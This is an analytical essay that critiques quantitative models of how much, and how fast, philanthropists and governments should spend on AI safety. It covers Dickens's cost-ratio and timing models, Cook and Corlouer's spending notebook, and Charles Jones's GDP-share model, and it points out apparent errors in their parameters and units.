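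However, D also determines the 12% chance of success. If every possible cost doubles while investment stays at $5.2 billion, that chance falls to 7% and the headline ratio drops from 1.7 to 1.0. If every cost halves, the ratio rises to 2.5. The cost therefore cancels only if one treats the chance of success as a separate input and holds it fixed.

The cancellation also requires the two costs to rise and fall together, and Dickens gives a reason to doubt that they do. He told a commenter that making an aligned AI care about animals is technically easy once general alignment is solved, but socially hard because many people won't want it. The cost of winning people over has no obvious connection to the cost of the technical work. If it were a flat $3 billion, alignment-to-animals would cost three times as much as alignment at the bottom of the range and 1/333 as much at the top.

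A ratio also doesn't show whether either option is worth funding. Dickens's first choice is advocacy for a pause in AI development, which he already preferred to marginal alignment research. He had been unsure whether alignment-to-animals might be even better, and takes the close result as weak evidence that it isn't. This follows only if pause advocacy beats general alignment by more than alignment-to-animals does, and the model has no estimate for pause advocacy. Comparing all three would require an absolute return for at least one of them, which depends on D.

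### Does marginal value fall in proportion to cost?

The rule is inconsistent with the model's own success curve. The next table compares the change the rule predicts in the marginal return with the change the curve gives when every possible cost is multiplied by the same factor and investment stays at $5.2 billion.

| Costs | Chance of success | Marginal return, relative to default | Prediction of the rule |
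|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower | 36% | 3 | 10 |
| Half | 17% | 1 | 2 |
| Default | 12% | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 7% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ten times higher | 0% | 0 | 0.1 |

Halving or doubling the cost does not change the marginal return. Total spending matters much more, as in Cotton-Barratt's model. Dickens's original argument, from September 2025, was closer to this, since in it cost-effectiveness fell as the amount invested rose.

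In a footnote, Dickens says we care about the probability that marginal funding tips the problem from unsolved to solved, but modelling that "made the math weird", so he gave every dollar proportional credit instead. He doesn't say what went wrong. One likely cause is that almost nobody has spent anything on alignment-to-animals. If the cheapest possible solution costs $100 million, the first dollar has no chance of completing it, and the marginal return jumps from zero to its highest value when spending reaches that threshold.

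Under proportional credit, an extra billion dollars covers an average of 7.7% of the alignment problem across the distribution of D. But about three quarters of this comes from scenarios where D is below $5.2 billion and existing spending is already enough. The extra billion actually raises the probability of success by 1.4 percentage points.

Alignment-to-animals matters most in these easy scenarios, because somebody solves general alignment in them, and it is also cheapest there, because its cost is a fraction of D. Multiplying its value by a flat 12% does not account for this. If we instead calculate expected progress on each problem across all values of D, and count alignment-to-animals only where alignment succeeds, it keeps 76% of its value and the headline ratio rises from 1.7 to about 11. Dickens may well reject that number, and the calculation still credits general alignment for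 dollars that change nothing. But a sixfold change is far larger than the gap between the two options in his results.

A comparison based on tipping points would need a forecast of total spending on alignment-to-animals. Suppose this work costs a tenth as much as general alignment and has the same shape of success curve. If it eventually receives $500 million, its marginal return is about ten times that of general alignment, as the rule predicts. If it receives $2 billion, the advantage is only 2.6 times, and if it never reaches $100 million, the return is zero. The rule is right only when the two problems receive money in proportion to their costs.

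### Correlated inputs

Dickens concedes that the model treats its inputs as independent even though some of them follow from shared beliefs. He thinks current approaches to alignment probably won't work and probably wouldn't produce an AI that is good for animals either. He therefore chose a low chance of solving alignment and a high chance that an aligned AI is good for animals, since a success would probably come from a better approach.

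Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, shows where the 70% comes from. He gives a 15% chance that current techniques, or extensions of them, turn out to work, and in that case a 50% chance that the AI is good for animals. He gives another 30% to futures where people have time to find a deeper solution, because AI takes longer than expected or humanity decides not to build superintelligence yet. A deeper solution has an 80% chance of being good for animals. The weighted average is:

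(0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) / 0.45 = 0.70

The average combines two cases that give different results. If we keep the 12%, the headline ratio rises from 1.7 to 2.9 when we assume that success comes from current techniques, and falls to 1.2 when we assume that it comes from a deeper solution.

These credences are also hard to reconcile with the 12%. The futures in the calculation add up to 45%, nearly four times as much. Part of the gap may arise because having time to solve alignment doesn't guarantee solving it, although the calculation weights the 30% as if it did. The 12% is much closer to the 15% for current techniques, but the corresponding chance of a good outcome for animals would then be 50%, not 70%.

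### The 2021 model of when to spend

The 2026 comparison takes total investment as an input, but in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens 2021), donors choose it. They start with a fixed amount of capital and decide once per decade how much to spend on safety research and how much to keep invested. AGI arrives at an unknown date. If research spending has reached a threshold D by then, the AI is friendly; otherwise, everyone dies.

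Both D and the arrival date follow log-normal distributions, and the user sets the median and standard deviation of each. The other two inputs are starting capital and the rate of return on investments. Donors get welfare equal to the logarithm of whatever capital is left when a friendly AGI arrives, and none if they go extinct. So the best schedule is the one that maximises this sum over all decades:

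P(AGI arrives in that decade) × P(D ≤ research spending so far) × ln(capital left)

Spending early protects against early AGI but gives up investment returns. A dollar invested at a real return of 5% a year grows to $1.63 after a decade. If each dollar of research were equally useful in both decades, spending early would be better only if the chance of AGI in the first decade were above about 39%.

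But dollars are not equally useful. A log-normal success curve is S-shaped, so returns increase at first and diminish later, and the width of the distribution of D determines where the change happens. For example, if the median is $10 billion (an invented figure) and we are 68% confident that D is between $5 billion and $20 billion, returns increase until spending reaches $6.2 billion, which favours saving up for a large push. If the 68% range is instead $1 billion to $100 billion, returns start to diminish at only $50 million, and the curve behaves much more like Cotton-Barratt's.

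Dickens reports how the best schedule changes with the median date of AGI:

| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate, as a share of capital |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | A peak of 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines therefore mean faster spending, though never above 5% a year in these cases. Spending falls again once the median date has passed without AGI, because under a log-normal distribution a long wait suggests the remaining wait is also long. Dickens calls this a toy model, useful for checking that the intuition about short timelines isn't a simple mathematical mistake. He doesn't report how changing the median or spread of D affects the schedule.

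Dickens comes closest in an example in the comments, where a reader asked about labour instead of money. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it would need in the median case, that recruiting and training made it grow by 20% a year, and that the median date of AGI was 2050. The best plan was to only build capacity until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. Waiting makes some sense because the field would grow about 200-fold by 2050, to twice the median requirement. But the plan would leave the world with no safety research if AGI came before 2050.

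William Kiely, another commenter, objected to the value placed on leftover capital. He argued that if a friendly AGI secures an enormous future, the leftover money is trivial, so donors should simply maximise the chance of reaching that future. The logarithm makes this problem worse, because the penalty for extinction depends on the unit of money. With $10 billion left, giving up half is worthwhile for a 3% relative increase in the chance of survival if we count in dollars, but requires a 43% increase if we count in billions.

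Dickens replied that an earlier draft had worked the way Kiely wanted. In that draft, shorter timelines also led to faster spending, but spending was far higher each decade and sometimes used the entire budget at once, usually in or just before the decade of greatest risk. He had added leftover capital because donors who can buy only safety research will obviously buy a lot of it, and the low spending rates depend on that addition.

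*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026), his latest timing model, does not include the amount of effort required to solve alignment. It assumes that money stops mattering once transformative AI arrives, and that a donor who knew the date would give an equal amount every year until then. If the date is equally likely to be five or ten years away, the donor spreads half the money over five years and half over ten, giving 15% of the original sum each year for the first five years and 5% a year after that. With a median of seven years until transformative AI, the first year's donation is around 20%.

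The model assumes equal giving instead of calculating the trade-off between early donations, which compound, and late ones, which draw on better information. One commenter, Peter McCluskey, said that his own giving depends a good deal on his expectation that other people will donate more later. In a threshold model, that expectation is a reason to give early, because an early donation also counts if AI arrives before the other money does.

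## Cook and Corlouer's model of when to spend

Like Dickens in 2021, Cook and Corlouer model how quickly funders should spend before AGI arrives. Dickens's model measures progress on alignment directly in dollars spent, but theirs includes several steps between spending and progress. In their model, some of what a funder buys this year loses its value later, and a large sum spent quickly buys less than the same sum spread over a decade. Tristan Cook, who worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, coded the model as a notebook with around 40 adjustable inputs.

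The model has a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder divides this money between research, influence and savings. Research covers anything that would help if the funder had complete control over the AI system, such as technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is the funder's degree of control over how AGI is developed, for example through personal contacts or government policy.

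### From money to preparedness

Three equations describe how capital (M), research (R) and influence (I) change over time. With the default values filled in, they are:

yearly change in M = r × M − spending on research − spending on influence

yearly change in R = (spending on research)^0.3 − 0.03 × R

yearly change in I = (spending on influence)^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25 × I

Here r is the growth rate of capital, and c is the amount of influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 on spending create strong diminishing returns within each year. Spending is measured in millions of dollars, so $100 million spent on research in one year buys about 4 units and $1 billion buys about 8. Ten times the money only doubles the research. Spreading the $1 billion evenly over ten years would buy about 40 units before depreciation.

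| Input | Default | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | $4 billion | $1 billion to $15 billion |
| Growth of capital, at first | 20% a year | 5% to 40% |
| Growth of capital, eventually | 8.5% a year | 3% to 15% |
| Exponent on research spending | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Exponent on influence spending | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Half-life of research | 23 years | 3.5 to 69 years |
| Half-life of influence | 2.8 years | 0.2 to 4.6 years |
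| Discount rate for other catastrophes | 2% a year | 0.5% to 5% |

These values are Cook's, and Corlouer doesn't necessarily endorse them. Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more".

Research depreciates because it can be forgotten or stop being relevant to the systems people are building. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, had already discussed how such nearsightedness affects the best time to work on a risk. Cook guessed that 1% to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. That implies a yearly loss of between 4% and 15%, so the default of 3% is slightly more optimistic than his own guess. (A stock of research that loses relevance has some of the same effects as a requirement that rises with AI capability.)

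Influence fades much faster, because the developers a funder has cultivated may fall behind others. It also gets more expensive as more groups compete for it. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy only 2% as much.

The two stocks combine into a single number, preparedness (S):

S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

The weight of 0.6 makes research somewhat more important than influence. The exponent of 0.3 controls how well one stock can replace the other. At 1, they would be perfect substitutes, and at a large negative value, preparedness would depend almost entirely on the scarcer stock. Cook chose a value in between because he thinks alignment is mainly a technical problem, but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

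Cook and Corlouer estimate that funders had spent $198 million on research since 2005 and $167 million on influence since 2015. With that spending history, their equations give roughly 26 units of research and 7 of influence in 2022, and a preparedness of about 17.

### The logistic curve and the three levels of difficulty

The probability that AGI turns out well, if it arrives when preparedness is S, follows a logistic curve:

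chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−l × (S − S0)))

S0 is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and l is the steepness of the curve. (The appendix on the institute's website leaves out the inverse, and without it the formula would give probabilities above 1.) The funder then chooses the spending schedule that maximises the sum, over all future years, of the probability that AGI arrives that year times the chance of success that year times the discount factor.

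This is closely related to the threshold model. If AI is safe once preparedness passes an unknown threshold, and our beliefs about that threshold form a bell-shaped distribution centred on S0, we get a logistic success curve. A low l means a wide distribution. But the threshold is in units of preparedness, so D, the required effort, has no fixed dollar value. The cost of reaching a given S depends on how fast the funder spends and how much has depreciated along the way.

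Users don't enter S0 directly. They state the chance of success if AGI arrived this year, along with l, and the notebook works out S0. The extra preparedness needed for even odds is:

ln((1 − current chance) / current chance) / l

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI arrived in 2022 | Steepness l | Extra units needed for even odds | Range containing the middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
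| Easy | 25% | 0.20 | 5.5 | 0 to 11 |
| Medium | 10% | 0.10 | 22 | 11 to 33 |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 | 42 to 86 |

The hard setting is nearly 12 times as far from even odds as the easy one, although the current chance of success differs only by a factor of six (4% in the hard setting and 25% in the easy one). The uncertainty about where the threshold lies is also four times as large in the hard setting. Because the distance and the uncertainty change together, readers can't tell from the published results which of them causes a difference between settings.

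The appendix gives a default steepness of 0.15 with a 10% current chance, but the footnotes for the medium setting give a steepness of 0.10. At 0.15, even odds are 15 units away instead of 22. The value of l also depends on measuring money in millions of dollars. If money were measured in billions, one unit would represent eight times as much research, so the same l would describe a much harder problem.

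Suppose the funder spends $600 million a year for eight years, split equally between research and influence. Under the default equations, this adds about 14 units of preparedness, nearly all of it from research, because spending on influence barely offsets depreciation and rising prices. The chance of success would then rise from 25% to about 84% in the easy case, from 10% to 31% in the medium case, and from 4% to 8% in the hard case.

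### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for each difficulty and three sets of arrival dates, with medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050. The next table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The last row gives ranges because the write-up is inconsistent. It gives the hard 2050 case as about 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different places. In every case, about half the money goes to research and half to influence.

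All of these rates are higher than what funders were spending, which Cook and Corlouer put at no more than 3% a year. Most are also far higher than the rates in Dickens's 2021 model, which gave some value to money left over after AGI, whereas Cook and Corlouer's model gives it none.

They also calculated how much better the best schedule is than spending a constant 4% a year, as a relative increase in the discounted probability of success:

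| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| Medium | 39% | 15% | 12% |
| Hard | 12% | 6% | 1.6% |

These figures are lower bounds within the model, partly because the solver may have missed better schedules. Timing matters least when alignment is hard. A 1.6% relative gain on a small probability is a very small absolute gain, so a funder who believes in the hard setting and a 2050 median has little reason to worry about the exact spending rate.

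### Why difficulty speeds up spending in one case and slows it down in others

In Cook and Corlouer's model, if AGI is likely by 2030, funders should spend faster when alignment is harder. If the median AGI date is 2040 or 2050, they should spend more slowly when it is harder. Cook and Corlouer call this result interesting but don't fully explain it, though the shape of the curve may explain it.

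| Difficulty | Points gained from the next unit in 2022 | Points gained from the next unit after 14 more | Most that one unit can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.8 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Medium | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.25 |

In the easy case, the funder starts close to the steepest part of the curve. Early spending quickly raises the chance of success and guards against AGI coming sooner than expected, so the funder should spend fairly quickly even if the median AGI date is 2050. But returns soon diminish. Once the chance of success is above 80%, the funder can hold some money back to replace influence as it fades, which keeps the spending rate down to 25% when the median is 2030.

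In the hard case, a unit of preparedness is worth about six times as much at the steepest part of the curve as at the start. With decades to go, the funder loses little by leaving the early years poorly protected, and capital can grow to fund more spending later. With a 2030 median, there isn't time for that. The curve also doesn't flatten out at any level the funder can reach by then, so it never makes sense to ease off.

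Two of their other results fit this explanation. When the funder starts with ten times as much money, the best spending rate is much higher, because the funder can reach the steep part. With a tenth of the money, the funder saves to reach it later.

Saving is also occasionally best in the model even when the median is 2030, which Cook and Corlouer call a "wager" on long timelines. Their example has a 0.1% current chance of success and a steepness of 0.1. Even odds are then 69 units away, about as far as in the hard case, but one more unit adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success now and could add 2.5 later. The wager also requires a low discount rate and research that can largely replace influence. They also found wagers on short timelines, where it can be best to spend fast even with a 2050 median if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence is quickly getting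 more expensive.

### What a dollar is worth

Cook and Corlouer also varied the starting capital while keeping the other inputs at their defaults.

| Starting capital | Discounted probability of success | Relative to default |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 0.044 | 0.14 |
| $400 million | 0.092 | 0.29 |
| $2 billion | 0.219 | 0.69 |
| $4 billion | 0.317 | 1 |
| $6 billion | 0.386 | 1.22 |
| $40 billion | 0.668 | 2.11 |

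Ten times the money gives about 2.1 times the utility. Although the success curve is S-shaped in preparedness, the returns to money diminish throughout the table. Going from $400 million to $2 billion adds about 8 percentage points per billion dollars, and going from $6 billion to $40 billion adds 0.8. With the default inputs, the diminishing returns within each year are apparently strong enough to cancel the increasing returns at the bottom of the curve. From $2 billion upwards, each doubling adds 10 to 12 percentage points, very close to Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns.

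An extra $400 million on top of the default $4 billion adds 1.5 points, or about $2.7 million per basis point. That looks cheap, but it applies only to worlds where the funder's work can make a difference. Cook and Corlouer tell users to set aside worlds where AGI will certainly go well whatever anyone does, and worlds where it will certainly go badly. If a is the probability of the first kind and b is the probability that the work matters, then:

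overall chance of success = a + b × (chance of success from the curve)

The best schedule is the same for any a and b, since adding a constant or multiplying by a constant doesn't change how the schedules rank. But the value of a dollar is multiplied by b. If 30% of worlds are safe regardless, 30% are doomed and 40% are undecided, a basis point costs $6.7 million instead of $2.7 million. A funder therefore needs an estimate of b to choose between AI safety and another cause, but not to schedule money already committed to AI safety.

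A user could easily enter the overall chance of success instead of the chance in the undecided worlds. With those probabilities, a 10% chance in the undecided worlds gives an overall chance of 34%. Entering 34% at the medium steepness would put even odds less than 7 units away instead of 22, and the notebook would produce a schedule for a much easier problem.

The cancellation also assumes that a and b are the same for every arrival date. Someone who thinks early AGI would probably lead to catastrophe regardless of spending should give early years less weight, which changes the spending schedule. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also separates how likely a timeline is from how much difference work would make in it.

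### Limitations and criticism

Cook and Corlouer consider the model's biggest weakness to be its treatment of other people's research. Progress by academics or anyone else outside the funder's control doesn't add to the model's stock of research. Users can approximate this progress by letting the stock grow by itself, which soon makes it explode, or by raising the discount rate to account for the chance that someone else solves the problem first. The omission is harmless if outsiders do little, and the funder's spending schedule hardly matters if they do a lot.

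In the model, arrival dates also don't depend on spending, so influence can't delay arrival. AI systems don't speed up safety research, and safety spending doesn't speed up AI development by drawing attention to it. The returns to spending stay constant over time, though Cook and Corlouer thought grantmakers could build up their capacity to spend money well.

Phil Trammell, an economist whose own models of patient philanthropy had reached different conclusions, made the sharpest criticism. He thought the general approach was largely right for a funder who controls the whole AI safety budget, but a funder who controls only part of it has to consider how the others will respond, which makes the problem game-theoretic and much harder to solve. Cook answered that people who fund work on AI risk share a goal, so treating them as one actor works well enough. He had started the project with a narrower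 area in mind that has a single large funder.

Trammell also found mistakes that he thought made the quantitative conclusions unreliable. One concerns the "fire alarm", an optional period just before AGI when the funder knows AGI is coming and can spend a share of the remaining money. Cook expected research spending to be much less productive during this period, so he lowered its exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. But whether a lower exponent means less research depends on the unit of money. In millions, $500 million buys 6.5 units of research at the normal exponent and 1.4 during the alarm. In billions, it buys 0.81 normally and 0.97 during the alarm, so spending would appear more productive during the alarm.

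Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, and that measuring money in millions avoids the reversal. Both points seem right, and the objection does not undermine the two tables of results above. He proposed keeping one exponent and adding a multiplier, but later wrote that he had never computed the corrected results. Little weight should therefore be given to the write-up's figures for the value of an alarm (36% more utility for a short one and 56% for a long one), or to its surprising finding that an alarm makes it best to spend faster beforehand. In his reply to Trammell, Cook expected good opportunities after an alarm to make it best to spend more slowly beforehand.

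Other commenters doubted the recommended rates. One thought that lowering the bar for grants enough to spend that much would clearly be a terrible idea, so the model had to be wrong somewhere. One possible flaw raised in the discussion is that the model assumes an endless supply of projects of gradually declining quality, when funders may already have paid for every project that seemed worthwhile. Another is that it leaves out the damage lavish spending could do to the whole movement's reputation. Both flaws would matter most at rates like 35%.

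In November 2022, Cook added a Monte Carlo version that varies nearly all the inputs to find a simple spending schedule that does well on average. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year. When the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. These rates are well below the 12% in the medium 2040 case, but above what funders were spending, which was at most 3%. Cook warned that he had used few samples. This version also allows spending after a fire alarm, which he thought probably lowered the rates. Within the model, the case for spending somewhat more than 3% is therefore fairly robust, but the case for spending 25% or 35% depends on being confident that AGI will come early.

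In a second model, the funder builds up capacity, such as skills and trust, then "crunches" by turning it into direct work that soon goes out of date. The recommended rate of crunching is 5–10% of capacity a year if the median arrival date is 2030, and at most about 3% if the median is later. Crunching is heaviest after the single most likely arrival date, which one commenter found so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model.

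### What has changed since 2022

The starting capital went out of date within weeks. Cook and Corlouer assumed that about 15% of $32.3 billion in effective altruist wealth would go to AI risk. But $17 billion of the $32.3 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed in November 2022. Without his wealth, the same method gives a starting capital of $2.3 billion, and going by the table above, utility falls by about a quarter.

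Since then the trend has reversed. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) estimates safety spending at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and predicts that billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares will soon become available. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* also predicts historically large increases in giving to AI safety. The funder bulletin's estimate of $1.8 billion in giving for 2026 alone is nearly half of the model's starting capital.

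The growth rate may also be too low. Under the defaults, untouched capital grows a little less than fourfold in ten years. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that philanthropists could plausibly multiply their money 10 to 100 times. They also argue that philanthropists should spend most of it during the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress, rather than before. In the model, this would be spending after the fire alarm, which is set to zero in the main results.

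MacAskill's draft estimate is that a large donor might give away 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, thinks it should be 30–50%, or roughly 9–15% a year. She argues that many future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies, so a donor who waits for AI investments to grow will be competing with other donors whose fortunes have grown just as much. A model with a single funder can't represent this argument.

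The arrival dates are also out of date. In October 2022 the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus was 2040. Most forecasters now expect it much sooner, so few would still use the 2040 or 2050 columns. Even the 2030 column assumes that the funder has eight years until the median arrival date. Someone who holds the same median at the end of 2026 has about half that time.

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares a median AGI date of 2027 with one of 2039. With Cook's best-guess inputs, a funder who was nearly certain of the later date and became nearly certain of the earlier one would gain 40% in utility by switching to the new best schedule. The opposite switch would gain 20%. A change of less than ten percentage points in the funder's confidence makes almost no difference. The biggest losses from a wrong date come in the hard setting,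 when a funder is wrongly sure that AGI is close and spends the money before it can grow enough to reach the steep part of the curve. Cook now leans towards donating more aggressively, because he thinks money probably won't be useful after AGI.

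## Charles Jones's model of national spending on AI risk

Cook and Corlouer model a funder that has already set money aside for AI risk. Jones asks how much a whole country should set aside, and his baseline inputs give 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. That figure depends on guesses about how well the spending works and, apparently, on a mix-up between one year and ten.

Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that US government agencies place on each life saved when they decide whether a regulation is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, if the spending worked. Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Neither argument includes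 any value for future generations. Shulman and Thornley defend government spending on catastrophic risks on the same basis in *Longtermism's Limited Role*.

### Two parameters for difficulty

In the model, a society divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which either happens or doesn't at the end of a period of T years. If it spends a share x of its income throughout the period, the risk is:

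δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ0 + φ × δ0 × exp(−αN × x)

Here δ0 is the risk if nobody spends anything. The parameter φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, so the risk never falls below (1 − φ) × δ0. N is the number of people, and α sets how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises.

Few people have any intuition about α. Jones therefore asks what share of the removable risk would disappear if society spent one full year's GDP on it, and calls that share ξ. One year's GDP spread over T years is x = 1/T, so:

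exp(−αN / T) = 1 − ξ, which gives αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ)

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending, δ0 | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP removes, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

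At the baseline, αN is 6.93, and the risk after society spends n years' worth of GDP is 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^n. Spending the first year's worth lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, the second lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%.

This curve is steepest at the start, so returns diminish from the first dollar, unlike on Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve. We can also read it as a threshold model. If the removable risk disappears all at once when spending reaches D, then D follows an exponential distribution, whose median at the baseline is one year's GDP. Under this distribution, we learn nothing from past failure about how much work remains, because as long as the job is unfinished, the next dollar has the same chance of finishing it.

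### The best level of spending

Society should keep spending until the last dollar removes just enough risk to make up for the consumption it replaces. Writing s for the best share of GDP, and W for the value of a life measured in years of consumption, the condition is:

exp(αN × s) = αN × φ × δ0 × W × (1 − s)²

The squared term reflects that people miss each dollar of consumption more when they have less of it. To get W, Jones starts by dividing $10 million by average consumption of $56,000, which gives about 180 years. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left when the risk arrives, which reduces the figure to 135, and discounting by 1% a year reduces it to about 122. With these numbers, both sides equal about 3 when s is 15.8%.

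| Case | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk (%) | Share of removable risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 | 67% |
| δ0 = 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 | 44% |
| δ0 = 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 | 80% |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.93 | 33% |
| φ = 0.8 | 20.8 | 0.39 | 76% |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.93 | 15% |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.57 | 87% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 | 44% |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62 | 75% |
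| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 | 44% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 | 76% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56 | 87% |

The two difficulty parameters affect the best level of spending differently. A higher φ always raises it because spending can remove more of the risk. φ appears in the condition only as part of the product φ × δ0, so someone who expects a 10% risk but thinks money can remove only a twentieth of it should spend as much as someone who accepts the baseline values.

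Raising ξ first increases optimal spending and then reduces it. When ξ is low, a dollar removes so little risk that it is usually better spent on consumption, so making dollars more effective justifies spending more of them on safety. When ξ is high, society soon runs out of risk it can remove. Solving Jones's equation for other values of ξ shows that spending peaks at about 0.47, very close to his baseline. At 0.99 the optimal share falls to 6.9%, slightly less than at 0.2. We therefore can't infer from a large recommended budget whether the modeller thinks safety is easy or hard.

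### When the best budget is zero

If the first dollar isn't worth spending, no later one is either, because returns only diminish. At s = 0 the left side of the condition is 1, so the best budget is zero whenever:

αN × φ × δ0 × W < 1

Since αN is roughly ξ × T when ξ is small, Jones simplifies this condition to ξ × T × WTP < 1, where WTP is the amount, in years of GDP, that people would pay to remove all the removable risk. The baseline WTP is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, or 4.2 without the approximation.

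That leaves a margin of only about a factor of four. With the other inputs at their baselines, the best budget is zero if φ is below 0.12, ξ is below 0.15 or δ0 is below 0.24%. Spending also climbs steeply just above these limits. Raising ξ from 0.15 to 0.2 raises the best budget from zero to 7.2% of GDP, or more than $2 trillion a year at the current size of the US economy.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain input evenly from the range in the first table. He repeated them with a modest concern for future people (one generation the size of today's population), and with δ0 ranging up to 10% instead of 2%.

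| Simulations | Average best spending | Runs with no spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

Hardly any runs in the main case fall between zero and 1% of GDP, because of the steep climb just above the limits.

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

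The baseline result fails a simple check because the spending costs more than the reduction in risk is worth. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 costs each person about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over the decade. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. By the argument Jones opens with, even removing the whole 1% would be worth only $100,000.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. A period lasts ten years, and the formula for αN counts all ten years of spending towards reducing the risk. But W measures the value of a life in single years of consumption, so the equation compares that value with one year's sacrifice instead of ten. The formulas above reproduce Jones's published table only if the mismatch is left in.

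We can correct it by dividing W by T. The baseline product then falls from 4.2 to 0.42, and the best budget is zero. Of the twelve cases in the table, only the one that counts a future generation still has a best budget above zero, and that budget drops from 29.5% of GDP to about 4.9%. In the main simulations, the best budget would be zero in roughly 85% of runs instead of a third.

Jones assumes a low risk, though. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but uses 1% to be conservative. For a ten-year period, the corrected model gives the same spending at any risk as the published model gives at a tenth of that risk. A 5% risk therefore justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk justifies the original 15.8%. Spending breaks even at a risk of about 2.4%. With δ0 drawn from 0 to 10%, spending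 would still be justified in about half the simulations. The corrected model can therefore still support a very large budget, but only if the risk is closer to what the surveyed researchers expect.

Jones has repeated the original numbers in later statements. The first public draft, from January 2025, already had the 15.8% baseline. The abstract of the published chapter, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, has the same headline figures and changes only the timing of the risk, from the next decade to the next "decade or two". In an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports an average of slightly more than 8%, no spending in about a third of the simulations, and a recommendation to spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

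Jones went on leave from Stanford on 30 June 2026 to become a paid employee of the AI developer Anthropic, according to the author's note in his *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of a later article on AI and growth. The spending model predates his move by more than a year.

### Where the values of φ and ξ come from

Jones assumes both ranges rather than estimating them from data. He ends his slides from July 2025 by asking what evidence there is on the effectiveness of mitigation spending. In his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he labels the simple value-of-life argument "incomplete" because it ignores effectiveness. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), he calls the effect of another billion dollars on the risk "a tricky question".

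A rougher calculation in the paper multiplies effectiveness (the percentage fall in risk from one percent more spending, set at 0.01), the risk (1%) and the value of life (180) to get 1.8% of GDP. These inputs are poorly constrained. The July slides get the same 1.8% with ten times the effectiveness and a tenth of the risk, and both versions put question marks beside the inputs. The calculation also treats a decade's spending as a single year's. On Jones's own curve, effectiveness is close to zero when spending is close to zero, about 0.0001 at $1 billion a year (his guess at current spending), and 0.01 only at about $90 billion a year.

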